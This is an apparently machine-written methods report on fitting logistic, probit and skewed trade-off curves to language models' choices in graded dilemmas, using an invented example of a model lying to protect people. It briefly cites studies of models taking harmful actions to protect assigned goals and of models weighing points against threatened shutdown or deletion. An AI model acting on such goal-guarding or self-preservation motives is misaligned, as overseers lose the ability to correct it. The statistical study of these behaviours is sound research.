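# Link functions and stakes axes in fitting value trade-off curves to language models

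## What does a trade-off curve measure, and what has to be chosen to fit one?

A trade-off curve shows how often a language model picks one of two conflicting options as the stakes on one side rise. To draw one, researchers write a dilemma in which the model can serve only one of two values. They ask it many times at each of several levels of one side's stakes, such as the number of people protected, the euros paid or the intensity of a pain. A dilemma asked this way is called a graded dilemma. Researchers then fit a smooth curve to the frequencies of the model's choices. The curve gives an exchange rate, which is the amount of one good equivalent to a given amount of another.

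The technique is older than language models. Psychologists use such curves to find how strong a stimulus must be before an observer detects it. Toxicologists use them to find the dose at which half the subjects respond, called the ED50 in a US Department of Agriculture statistical document. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, applied the technique to a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Picking 3 also brought a stipulated moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. They ran each pain level 50 times per model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ all switched from mostly taking the points to mostly avoiding the pain once the rating passed some threshold. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) varies how much money honesty costs the user, who loses a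 raise of $1,000 to $100,000 by crediting a teammate for an analysis.

From here on, this report uses a simpler dilemma with invented numbers. A model can tell a lie that protects N people, or tell the truth and leave them exposed. It lies in 8 of 40 runs (20 percent) at N = 10 and in 16 of 40 runs (40 percent) at N = 100. The goal is to estimate how many people the lie must protect before the model tells it half the time.

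### From answers to choice probabilities

The model does not give the same answer on every run, mostly because its output is partly random. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate token, and software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature zero, the software should always choose the token with the highest score, but a little variation can remain. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested ten model configurations, some at temperature zero, on 100 moral scenarios three times each. The yes-or-no verdict changed between repeats on up to seven scenarios per configuration.

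Temperature can matter much more than that. In an insider-trading test in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), changing the temperature moved one model's rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every setting. A reported frequency is therefore incomplete without the temperature at which it was measured.

Wording and layout also make answers vary. Yuan and colleagues found that models tend to choose whichever option comes last, and that paraphrasing a dilemma reverses deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. The usual remedy for the order effect is to ask in both orders and pool the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering*, which derives exchange rates from pairwise choices among hundreds of outcomes. One such rate, given as an example in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026),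 is how many US lives a model values as much as one Japanese life. With pooling, the invented 20 percent could be an average of 10 percent with the lie listed first and 30 percent with the lie listed last.

The choice probability is the share of runs at a given stakes level in which the model picks the option whose stakes vary. To calculate it, researchers have to decide how to treat runs in which the model chooses neither option. Keeling and colleagues counted a refusal to play as a failure to maximise points, and at one pain level Claude 3 Opus refused 78 percent of the time. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, record such responses separately and compute the preference only from runs in which the model settles the conflict. The two methods can give very different results. For example, if 40 runs held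 8 lies, 22 truthful answers and 10 evasions, the model would lie in 20 percent of all runs and in 27 percent of those where it either lied or told the truth.

The observed share of lies also has sampling error. If the runs are independent and share one underlying probability p, the number of lies in n runs follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p), as Rodríguez derives in *Logit Models for Binary Data*. The observed share then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For 40 runs at 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.25/40) = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. At the invented 20 and 40 percent, it is 6.3 and 7.7 points.

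The formula breaks down when the lying rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, and it gives an error of zero when a model tells no lies in 40 runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Wilson score interval, which works better in small samples. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 9 percent for no lies in 40 runs, and from about 10 to 35 percent for 8 lies in 40.

The independence assumption is less likely to hold. Forty runs of one wording give an estimate for that wording only, and another wording of the same dilemma may have a different underlying probability. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, allowed for this by resampling whole experimental conditions instead of single runs. Its intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. The factor will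 differ between designs, but a binomial error is best read as a minimum.

When a developer exposes token probabilities, researchers can avoid sampling error. Jaipersaud and Creager restrict the answer to two labels, A and B, and compute the choice probability from the difference between their logits. They still average over swapped options and paraphrases because the probabilities depend on wording. This method works only when the answer is a single token.

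### The equation behind the curve

Most curves in this literature are special cases of one equation:

p = floor + (ceiling − floor) × F(a + b × g(N))

The function g places the stakes, N, on an axis. On a linear axis, g(N) is N. On a logarithmic axis, it is log N, so equal ratios of N become equal steps. The numbers a and b define a straight line along that axis, where b is the slope and the intercept a shifts the curve sideways.

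A straight line is unbounded, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so F maps any number into that range. Its inverse is the link function, which transforms the choice probability into a quantity that researchers assume changes linearly along the stakes axis. The most common is the logistic link, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), for which F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Rodríguez gives a good reason for using such a scale, which is that equal steps in log-odds change the probability less as it nears 0 or 1. For example, an incentive that raises the log-odds by 0.4 raises a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent, but one of 95 percent only to 97 percent. Other links also have this property, including the probit and the asymmetric complementary log-log. Rodríguez's *Other Choices of Link* derives these two from other probability distributions.

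The floor and ceiling are the lowest and highest choice probabilities that the curve can reach. Many fits set them to 0 and 1 without comment, which assumes that the model would lie every time if the stakes were high enough. If a model evades the question in 10 percent of runs whatever the stakes, its ceiling is 0.9 when those runs are included in the total.

*The psychometric function I* shows how much fixing the curve's ceiling at the wrong value can distort the fitted slope. In its example, an observer completes six blocks of about 50 trials each on a visual detection task, with a perfect score in the last and easiest block. If the observer instead blinks on the final trial and guesses wrongly, that single error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 when the ceiling is held at 1. An error is extremely improbable where the curve is close to 1, so the fit can accommodate it only by becoming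 shallower. When the ceiling is free to drop slightly, the slope barely changes, to 1.062. Language models also make stray errors, so the same problem applies to curves fitted to their choices.

The indifference point is the level of stakes at which the fitted choice probability is 50 percent. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), which reran the points game with threats such as shutdown and deletion in place of pain, calls it the switch point. When F is symmetric and the floor and ceiling are 0 and 1, the indifference point is the N at which a + b × g(N) = 0, because a symmetric F equals one half exactly at zero.

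### One fit by hand

With a logistic link, a base-10 logarithmic stakes axis, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the invented data become two points on a line.

| People protected (N) | log10 N | Lies in 40 runs | Choice probability | Odds of lying | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 1 to 4 | −1.386 |
| 100 | 2 | 16 | 0.40 | 2 to 3 | −0.405 |

The points are one unit apart on the axis, so the slope is the difference between their log-odds: −0.405 − (−1.386) = 0.981 per tenfold increase in N. The line passes through −1.386 at log10 N = 1, so its intercept is −1.386 − 0.981 = −2.367. The fitted log-odds, −2.367 + 0.981 × log10 N, equal zero at log10 N = 2.413, so on this fit one lie trades evenly against protecting about 259 people.

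The slope of 0.981 means that each tenfold increase in the number of people multiplies the odds of lying by e^0.981, or about 2.67. The probability of lying rises fastest at the indifference point, at a rate of about 25 percentage points per tenfold increase.

The figure of 259 is fragile because it lies beyond the highest level tested, where there are no data to show the shape of the curve, and because it depends heavily on single runs. If the model had lied 17 times at N = 100 instead of 16, the same arithmetic would give about 190 people; with 15 lies it would give about 383. A change of one answer in 40 is well within the sampling error, but it would lower the exchange rate by about a quarter or raise it by almost half.

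Lowering the ceiling to 90 percent and solving again has a smaller effect here, moving the indifference point to about 271. The simple rule a + b × g(N) = 0 now gives the middle of the curve instead, at about 165 people, where the choice probability is 45 percent. If the ceiling were below 50 percent, there would be no indifference point.

Temperature, by contrast, can change the slope without changing the exchange rate. When the answer is a single token from one fixed prompt, the software divides the logits by the temperature, which divides the log-odds by the same number. If the invented runs used a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 would double both log-odds and turn 20 and 40 percent into about 6 and 31 percent. The line would be twice as steep but would still cross zero at 259. This result fails when the model reasons before answering, or when researchers pool several prompts, because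 log-odds do not average the way probabilities do. Probabilities of 10 and 30 percent average to 20 percent, but the average of their log-odds corresponds to 17.9 percent.

Two levels and two unknowns allow an exact solution. Real studies have more levels, and then no line passes through every point. For example, an invented third level might have 22 lies in 40 runs at N = 1,000. The line above predicts 64 percent there, but the observed rate is 55 percent. Researchers therefore fit the curve by maximum likelihood, using a computer to find the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. The computer maximises the sum, over all levels, of y ln p + (n − y) ln(1 − p), where y is the number of lies in n runs and p is the curve's value at that level. For the three levels, this gives a slope of about 0.78 and fitted probabilities of 21, 37 and 56 percent. The curve misses every point slightly,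 and the indifference point moves to roughly 470 people.

Mikaelson and colleagues fitted their curves this way, with 50 runs at each of 11 levels, after expanding the counts into single yes-or-no outcomes. Expanding the counts does not change the estimates, because grouped and individual data have the same likelihood up to a constant. The method fails under perfect separation, when every run below some level has one outcome and every run above it has the other. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the slope has no finite estimate. Keeling and colleagues ran into this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they described the pain in words instead of numbers, and they left the model off that plot.

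The figure of 259 depends on two choices made without argument. The first was to use a logit link, which assumes that the log-odds, rather than some other transformation of the choice probability, change linearly along the stakes axis. The second was to make that axis logarithmic, so that going from 10 people to 100 counts as the same step as going from 100 to 1,000. The invented data cannot support either choice, because with only two levels, a probit curve, an asymmetric curve or a logistic curve on a linear axis would also pass exactly through 20 and 40 percent.

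## Do logistic and probit links give different answers?

Logistic and probit links usually give almost the same exchange rate. In the worked example, the indifference point is 259 people with a logistic curve through two points and 270 with a probit curve through the same points. The two estimates nearly match once the data include a lying rate of at least 50 percent. With the third level included (22 lies in 40 runs at N = 1,000), maximum likelihood gives 468 people with the logistic link and 467 with the probit.

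The two formulas are:

logistic: p = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

probit: p = Φ(t)

Here t is the straight line a + b × g(N), and Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The two links give slopes in different units. For the same data, a logistic slope is about 1.7 times the probit slope (0.981 against 0.588 in the two-point example), so slopes from papers that use different links need converting before comparison.

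The two links also correspond to different explanations of why answers vary from run to run. These explanations are mostly guesswork for people, but part of the explanation is known exactly for language models, and it supports the logistic link in one narrow case.

### Two kinds of noise

Economists derive both links from a random utility model. Each option has a fixed value V, random noise ε is added to that value on each run, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. In the running example, the model lies when V(lie) + ε(lie) is greater than V(truth) + ε(truth), which is the same as ε(truth) − ε(lie) being less than D = V(lie) − V(truth). The probability of lying is therefore the cumulative distribution of the noise difference, evaluated at D. Any distribution would give a curve, and *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) lists the Cauchy and the uniform as alternatives.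 The uniform gives a straight line between 0 and 1.

If the noise on each option is normal with variance 1/2, the difference between the two noise terms is normal with variance 1, and the curve is the probit. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution with cumulative distribution function exp(−e^(−x)), the difference follows a logistic distribution, as Heckman (2023) notes in *Probabilistic Choice Models*. To prove this, suppose the noise on the lie is x. The model picks the lie if the noise on the truth is below x + D, which has probability exp(−e^(−x−D)). To average over x, write u = e^(−x), which has density e^(−u), and integrate e^(−u) × e^(−u × e^(−D)) from zero to infinity. The result is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), the logistic curve.

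Normal noise is a natural assumption when many small influences add up. Gumbel noise suits cases where the largest of many influences dominates (*Binary choice*, lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL).

Another interpretation of the same curves, common in toxicology, is that each run has its own switching level, a number of people above which the model lies and below which it tells the truth. The choice probability at N is the share of runs whose switching level is below N. A probit fit estimates the mean, −a/b, and standard deviation, 1/b, of the switching levels on the base-10 log scale. In the two-point example these are 2.43 and 1.70, so about two thirds of runs would have switching levels between 5 and 13,500 people. We cannot tell from choice frequencies which interpretation is right, because noisy values and shifting thresholds give the same formulas.

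Some economists derive S-shaped curves without assuming a noise distribution. They model a chooser for whom learning which option is better has a cost. According to Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, the best strategy follows a modified logit formula when Shannon's mutual information measures that cost, and other costs produce other curves. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, uses a cost that makes nearby cases hard to distinguish and derives an S-curve that gets steeper as payoffs rise. A graded dilemma states its stakes outright, which leaves the language model little to learn, so this work gives only a weak reason to prefer either link.

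### The logistic curve built into sampling

When a language model answers with a single token, its software applies softmax, a formula that gives each token a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Suppose the label A stands for the lie and B for the truth. The normalising constant cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves:

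ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (z_A − z_B)/T

The log-odds of A over B equal the logit gap divided by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this is a random utility model in which the logits are the values and the temperature sets the size of the Gumbel noise. Some software actually adds Gumbel noise when sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common method that divides each logit by the temperature, adds a random Gumbel number and picks the token with the highest total.

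This result applies only to the share of A among answers that are either A or B. If some probability goes to other tokens, a curve for all runs can still have a ceiling below 1. The result also fails if the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, because an option with a small probability would then never appear.

A bigger limitation is that the curve is logistic in the logit gap, while researchers want a curve in the stakes. The two match only if the gap changes linearly along the stakes axis, and softmax doesn't guarantee that. A gap that grew faster farther from the indifference point could give a probit curve instead. To produce the probit's probabilities of 50, 84.1, 97.7 and 99.87 percent at equal steps along the axis, the gap at temperature 1 would have to be 0, 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61, with increments growing from 1.67 to 2.85.

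How the gap depends on stakes remains an open question, but researchers can study it directly when they have access to the logits. Buchanan and Foster had models choose between assets with different expected returns and risks in a portfolio task. They read the logits of open-weight models and estimated the same quantities for closed models from repeated answers. The models' choices changed smoothly with return and risk. However, Buchanan and Foster assumed a quadratic utility function, so their estimates do not establish that the gap has that shape.

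They also found that a model's ranking of assets was more stable than the strength of its preferences. Moving an option could change the value the model gave it, and adding a plainly worse third asset could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. A slope measured with one layout may therefore not hold for another, even if the model still prefers the same option.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared token probabilities with sampled choices in a study of demand for Pampers, with 1,000 runs at each temperature. At temperature 1 the two had nearly identical means, but the sampled choices varied much more. Above 1.8 the model's answers became nonsensical, which limits how far experiments can raise the temperature.

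### A test that uses temperature

In the worked example, halving the temperature doubled the slope and left the indifference point at 259 people. Researchers can turn this into a test that needs no access to logits. If the gap is a straight line, α + β × g(N), then:

log-odds = α/T + (β/T) × g(N)

The slope is β/T, and the log-odds are zero at g(N) = −α/β at any temperature. The indifference point stays fixed even if the gap is curved, because a gap of zero always gives even odds.

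Researchers run the test by fitting the curve at several temperatures and checking that the indifference point stays fixed and slope × T is constant. If either check fails by more than sampling error, the frequencies did not come from one softmax applied to one prompt. The test cannot distinguish a logistic from a probit curve on the stakes axis, though, because at each level of stakes the log-odds scale with 1/T however the gap varies with stakes.

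Published results are broadly consistent with an indifference point that stays fixed as temperature changes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates willingness to pay, which is a ratio of two fitted coefficients, so temperature should cancel out. Its estimates at temperature 0 were generally representative of those at 0.7, although the spread at 0.7 varied a lot between models. Mazeika and colleagues used a model that assumes normal noise, as the probit does, and found that the fitted average values of outcomes correlated above 0.99 across temperatures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 countries in almost the same order at five lower temperatures as at temperature 1, with average rank correlations of at least 0.976.

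Correlations and rankings ignore scale, so they cannot show whether the slope changes with temperature as predicted. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It estimated how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility at several temperatures when triaging insurance claims and choosing between gambles on urns. The sensitivity parameter is a slope, and it fell as temperature rose for GPT-4o. The data were inconclusive for Claude. The fall is consistent with softmax, but it does not establish the exact 1/T scaling that softmax predicts for single-token answers.

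Helzner also shows why one temperature is not enough to interpret a slope. Choices reveal only the product of the sensitivity and the difference in utility between options, so a steep curve could come from strong preferences or from little noise.

### A fitted scale that is not temperature

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these two sources of steepness. The study covers 20 moral dilemmas, ten models in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million runs, all at temperature 1 in the main panel. Huang first asked each model to rate both courses of action on numerical scales. The difference between the ratings, averaged over 24 forms of the question, gives a stance θ between −1 and 1. Huang then asked for a forced choice and fitted this logistic curve:

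p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/w))

The offset m measures how far a feature of the question, such as whether "yes" endorses or rejects the action, moves the curve sideways. The width w (s in Huang's notation) measures how gradually the choice changes with stance. If m is zero and θ is 0.1, a width of 0.03 gives a choice probability of 97 percent, while a width of 0.95 gives 53 percent. The fitted widths covered that range even though every run used the same temperature.

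As a control, Huang estimated the actual sampling temperature of two open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Nemotron family, by comparing the log-odds of their sampled answers with the log-odds computed from their logits. The estimates were 0.90 for Qwen and 1.00 for Nemotron, close to the setting of 1. The same models had widths of only 0.27 to 0.30, which roughly halved when the models reasoned before answering. This is good evidence that the width mostly reflects how strongly the logit gap responds to stance, and is separate from sampling noise.

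It is much weaker evidence for the logistic link itself, because Huang assumes that link for both forms of each question. The fit also assumes that the form of the question shifts the curve by equal amounts in opposite directions, and that a model with a stance of zero is indifferent when those shifts cancel. With 18 dilemmas in the main panel, a probit curve would probably have fitted about as well.

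### Why pooling and reasoning break the rule

An average of several logistic curves is not itself logistic. Suppose each wording of a dilemma has a logistic curve with the same slope b, but its own indifference point. If those points are normally distributed along the stakes axis with standard deviation s, the slope of the pooled curve is approximately:

b/√(1 + 0.346 × b² × s²)

The approximation works because the two links are similar. A logistic curve is close to a probit curve with 0.588 times the slope, and 0.588² is 0.346. Averaging a probit curve over normally distributed thresholds gives another probit curve, because the variances add, and converting that curve back to the logistic scale gives the formula. McFadden's survey gives the general case, a logit averaged over people with different tastes, as an integral that researchers have to evaluate numerically.

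For example, if b = 4 per tenfold increase in stakes and s = 0.5 (so a typical wording moves the indifference point by a factor of about three), the pooled slope is 4/√2.384, or about 2.6. Reading that slope as the model's consistency on a single wording would underestimate that consistency by about a third.

The temperature test fails on this pooled curve. Halving the temperature doubles each wording's slope to 8, but the pooled slope rises only from 2.6 to 3.1. It cannot exceed 3.4 at any temperature, because the wordings still switch at different points. Changing the temperature can also move the pooled indifference point. Suppose three wordings have equal slopes and indifference points of 100, 100 and 1,000 people. At a temperature near zero, the pooled curve crosses 50 percent at 100 people, where two of the three wordings switch. At a very high temperature, it crosses at about 215,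 the average of the three points on the log scale.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports a case where choice frequencies barely change with temperature. In one task, open-weight models received a strategy that assigned probabilities to two actions. Nemotron chose the less likely action in about 37 percent of replies at every temperature, because it favoured the action that the prompt named, whatever its probability. The 37 percent mostly reflects differences between prompts. If it had come from a single prompt at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.25 would have reduced it to about 11 percent. Qwen3.8 behaved more as expected, and its share of less likely actions rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent as temperature increased.

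Pooling can also make a model look indecisive when the question format is biased. Some of Huang's configurations had offsets of up to about 0.4. With that offset and a width of 0.3, averaging the two forms of a question gives a curve whose slope in the middle is only two thirds that of either form. The average still crosses 50 percent in the right place if the offsets are equal and opposite, so swapping the order of options preserves the exchange rate better than the slope.

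A similar problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the final answer may follow almost automatically from it. The choice probability is then an average over many possible lines of reasoning, and changing the temperature also changes which of them are likely. The threshold reading seems more natural here because each line of reasoning produces its own switching level. If many small influences determine those levels, a probit link is at least as easy to defend as a logistic one.

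A model may not reason even when its settings allow it. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5 percent of calls at low effort, and a median of seven tokens with a budget of 8,000. Before applying the softmax argument, researchers should check how many reasoning tokens the model used.

### How many runs it takes to tell them apart

Once the slopes are matched, the logistic and probit curves differ by at most about 1 percentage point at any level of stakes. They differ most near choice probabilities of 28 and 72 percent, and again near 3 and 97 percent. Far into the tails, the absolute difference is tiny but the ratio between the two probabilities grows, which matters for predictions beyond the tested stakes.

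Detecting a difference this small takes thousands of runs per level. Suppose the true curve is logistic and researchers test seven evenly spaced levels, with choice probabilities from about 5 to 95 percent. They would need about 2,200 runs per level to have an 80 percent chance of rejecting the best-fitting probit curve at the 5 percent significance level. If they tested five levels with choice probabilities between 20 and 80 percent, they would need almost 90,000 runs per level, because a probit curve with the right slope matches the logistic almost perfectly in that range. Both figures assume independent runs, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Keeling and colleagues used 50 runs per level, as did Mikaelson and colleagues.

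Statisticians reached similar conclusions long before language models. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) describes tests that Chambers and Cox proposed in 1967, which take one link as the null hypothesis and the other as the alternative, then swap them. These tests need relatively large samples to have much power. Giles also reports that Chen and Tsurumi compared five model-selection criteria in 2010 and found that they needed at least 1,000 observations. None of the five worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. This is a problem for graded dilemmas, because centring the stakes on the indifference point produces balanced data.

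Because the two links are so similar, the choice between them matters fairly little when estimating an indifference point. Simpson (1995), in *A comparison of six methods to estimate thresholds from psychometric functions*, simulated choice data from three curves and estimated each curve's threshold, its 50 percent point, 100 times with every method. One curve was asymmetric, another was exactly logistic on a logarithmic axis, and the third mixed logistic and probit responses at random to avoid favouring either. The methods included probit, logit and normit analysis. Normit analysis uses the same normal curve as probit but fits it by minimising a chi-square statistic instead of maximising likelihood. These three methods gave nearly identical thresholds, with correlations always above 0.95.

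The fitting method made more difference than the link. When Simpson transformed the observed frequencies and fitted an unweighted straight line, the thresholds for the asymmetric curve shifted by 0.07 log units with the normal transformation and 0.09 with the logistic. Both transformations turn frequencies near 0 and 1 into large negative or positive numbers, which have far too much influence on an unweighted line. The hand calculation with two points avoids this problem because the line passes through both exactly, but fits to three or more levels need maximum likelihood or proper weights.

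## When does an asymmetric link fit better?

An asymmetric link fits better when the choice probability approaches 0 and 1 at different rates along the chosen stakes axis. But a floor or ceiling can produce the same pattern, and even a constant refusal rate of 5 percent can make a symmetric curve look clearly skewed.

### Two skewed links

The most common asymmetric link is the complementary log-log, and the log-log is its mirror image:

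complementary log-log: ln(−ln(1 − p)) = t, so p = 1 − exp(−e^t)

log-log: −ln(−ln p) = t, so p = exp(−e^(−t))

As before, t is the straight line a + b × g(N). As t increases, the complementary log-log curve rises slowly from 0 and approaches 1 quickly, as *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) notes. The log-log curve does the opposite.

| Link | p at t = 0 | t at p = 50% | Distance in t from 50% down to 5% | Distance in t from 50% up to 95% |
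|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Complementary log-log | 63.2% | ln(ln 2) = −0.367 | 2.60 | 1.46 |
| Log-log | 36.8% | −ln(ln 2) = 0.367 | 1.46 | 2.60 |

With either skewed link, setting a + b × g(N) to zero does not give the indifference point. In the two-point example, where the model lies in 20 percent of runs at 10 people and 40 percent at 100, the complementary log-log line is −2.328 + 0.828 × log10 N. The indifference point is 234 people, where the line equals −0.367. The line equals zero at 647 people, where the model would lie 63 percent of the time. For the log-log link, the indifference point is 313 people, but setting the line to zero gives 70.

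The complementary log-log link follows from assuming that each of the N people gives the model a small, independent chance c of lying. The model tells the truth only if none of them leads it to lie, which has a probability of about e^(−cN). The probability of lying is then p = 1 − e^(−cN), so ln(−ln(1 − p)) = ln c + ln N. This is a complementary log-log curve on a logarithmic axis, with a slope of 1 per unit of ln N, or 2.30 per tenfold increase. The slope of 0.828 in the example is much lower, so this assumption does not fit those data.

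The random utility model is harder to reconcile with skew. If the noise on the two options is independent and has the same distribution, their noise difference is symmetric around zero, so the choice curve is symmetric in the value gap. Any skew must then come from how the gap changes with stakes. For a single-token answer at temperature 1, a complementary log-log curve requires a logit gap of ln(exp(e^t) − 1). At t = −2, 0 and 2, that gap is −1.93, 0.54 and 7.39, so it would have to grow much faster at high stakes. Temperature rescales the whole gap, so the same prompt could follow this link exactly at only one temperature.

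### One curve on two axes

Psychologists who study perception often fit a Weibull curve, p = 1 − exp(−(N/α)^β), with stakes on a linear axis. Here α sets the position and β the steepness. Because (N/α)^β equals exp(β ln N − β ln α), the formula can be rewritten as:

ln(−ln(1 − p)) = β ln N − β ln α

This is the complementary log-log link on a logarithmic axis. Psychologists call that version the Gumbel curve. (It is the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution behind the logistic choice model, whose cumulative function gives the log-log curve.)

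Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions* demonstrates the identity with data. An observer detects a pattern at contrasts of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 and answers correctly on 58, 62, 78, 85 and 95 of 100 trials, respectively. Both fits hold the floor at 0.5, because guessing is right half the time, and the ceiling at 0.99. The Weibull fit on the linear axis and the Gumbel fit on the logarithmic axis have the same slope parameter, 0.9380, and the same log-likelihood, −249.8085. Their thresholds are 0.0594 and −1.2260, and the second is the base-10 logarithm of the first.

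Those thresholds mark the point 63.2 percent of the way from floor to ceiling. Palamedes also fits the same curve as the Quick function, whose threshold marks the halfway point, and gets a threshold of 0.0402. Two papers could therefore report thresholds almost 50 percent apart for identical curves.

Readers therefore need to know the axis to judge a link. A Weibull fit on a linear axis and a complementary log-log fit on a logarithmic axis are the same model. Skew also depends on the axis. The logistic curve with an indifference point of 259 people is symmetric in log N but heavily skewed in plain N, where it reaches 25 percent about 240 people below that point and 75 percent about 3,150 people above it. In the fitting program psignifit, users choose a "sigmoid" (the S-shape) and a "core" (the transformation of the stimulus) separately, which gives 30 families of curves.

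### Letting the data set the skew

Instead of choosing a skewed link in advance, researchers can add a parameter that controls skew and estimate it with the others. Scobit, short for skewed logit, does this with the formula

p = 1 − 1/(1 + e^t)^α

The parameter α here is unrelated to the Weibull threshold. When α = 1, the curve is logistic. When α is below 1, the curve approaches its upper limit of 1 more slowly. As α grows, the curve converges to the complementary log-log, provided the intercept is adjusted. The indifference point is at t = ln(2^(1/α) − 1).

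The asymmetric family that Aranda-Ordaz proposed in 1981 contains the same curves, with λ = 1/α as the shape parameter and a shifted intercept. Stukel's 1988 family has two parameters, one that bends the log-odds above 50 percent and one that bends them below. Setting both to zero gives the logistic curve. Since the bending starts at 50 percent, the indifference point is still where a + b × g(N) = 0.

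According to the manual page for Stata's *scobit* command, a scobit curve can be steepest only at probabilities below about 63 percent. To put the steepest point higher, researchers have to fit the other outcome, which here means modelling truths instead of lies. The two fits generally disagree, so researchers using scobit have to specify which choice they counted as a success.

The larger problem is that α is hard to estimate precisely. The Stata page fits scobit to 74 cars, using fuel economy to predict whether each is foreign, and estimates α at 0.64, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0003 to 1,286. In the ordinary logistic model, fuel economy is a clear predictor, with a p-value of about 0.0007 implied by the log-likelihoods on the page. When α is also estimated, the 95 percent interval for the fuel economy coefficient runs from −0.29 to 0.65. In a second example, with 26,200 observations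 of women's union membership, the fit converges only with a loosened tolerance. *Alternatives to Logistic Regression (Brief Overview)*, a University of Notre Dame teaching note, reports little success in getting scobit to work at all.

A graded dilemma is a better setting because researchers choose the stakes. Suppose the true curve is logistic and they run 50 trials at each of seven levels, with log-odds evenly spaced from −3 to 3. The large-sample standard error of α is then 0.67, so estimates of 0.4 or 2 would not be unusual. Compared with a logistic fit, the standard error of the indifference point is about a third larger. The standard error of b is 2.5 times as large, because changes in α and b can offset each other. The steepness of the curve at 50 percent loses only about 3 percent in precision, so it is better to report than b.

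A link with the wrong skew can bias the coefficients, as it did in simulations by Czado and Santner cited in *Regression models for binary data* (2024). *A Multinomial Probit Model for Asymmetric Choice Responses* (2026) simulated choices that responded asymmetrically to price. A probit with a skew parameter closely tracked the true choice probabilities and gave better probabilistic predictions than the symmetric version.

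Whether to add the extra parameter depends on what researchers want to know. In *Noncanonical Links in Generalized Linear Models*, Czado and Munk (1996) compared data on the age at which girls in Warsaw first menstruated with data on bottles returned for different deposits. Replacing the logistic link changed the fitted probabilities by about the same amount in both datasets, but it changed the fitted odds far more in the Warsaw data. Odds are most sensitive to small changes in probability when the probability is near 0 or 1. Researchers can often omit the parameter if they need only the indifference point, but they may need it to predict rare lies at low stakes.

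Some statisticians recommend asymmetric links when one outcome is much more common than the other. This is a weak reason to use one in a graded dilemma, because the balance of outcomes depends on which stakes the researchers tested.

### What could make a model's choices skewed

No study cited here tests whether a language model's choice curve is skewed along the stakes axis, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

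An asymmetric link may fit better if a model lies in most runs once the stakes are noticeable, but in a minority of runs lies only when they are enormous. That would produce the shape of a log-log link. Pooling over wordings could have the same effect, even if each wording has a symmetric curve. For example, suppose three wordings have logistic slopes of 4 per tenfold increase in stakes and indifference points of 100, 100 and 1,000 people. Their average curve crosses 50 percent at about 176 people. From there, the lying rate drops to 5 percent if the stakes fall by a factor of 7.5, but the stakes have to rise by a factor of 16 for it to reach 95 percent.

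The complementary log-log link would suit the reverse pattern, in which the model lies in a few runs even when the stakes are trivial and in almost all runs once the stakes are high. The lies at trivial stakes might occur because the model's reasoning sometimes treats the lie as harmless.

The nearest evidence comes from prompts that push a model toward one side. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two groups to save, then added a cue favouring one group or the other. In 44 percent of the conditions where the model had shown no detectable preference before the cue, matched cues in opposite directions had significantly different effects on the log-odds. A skewed curve would contribute to such a difference, but so would cues of unequal strength. Some cues also moved the choice away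 from the group they favoured, which no link function explains.

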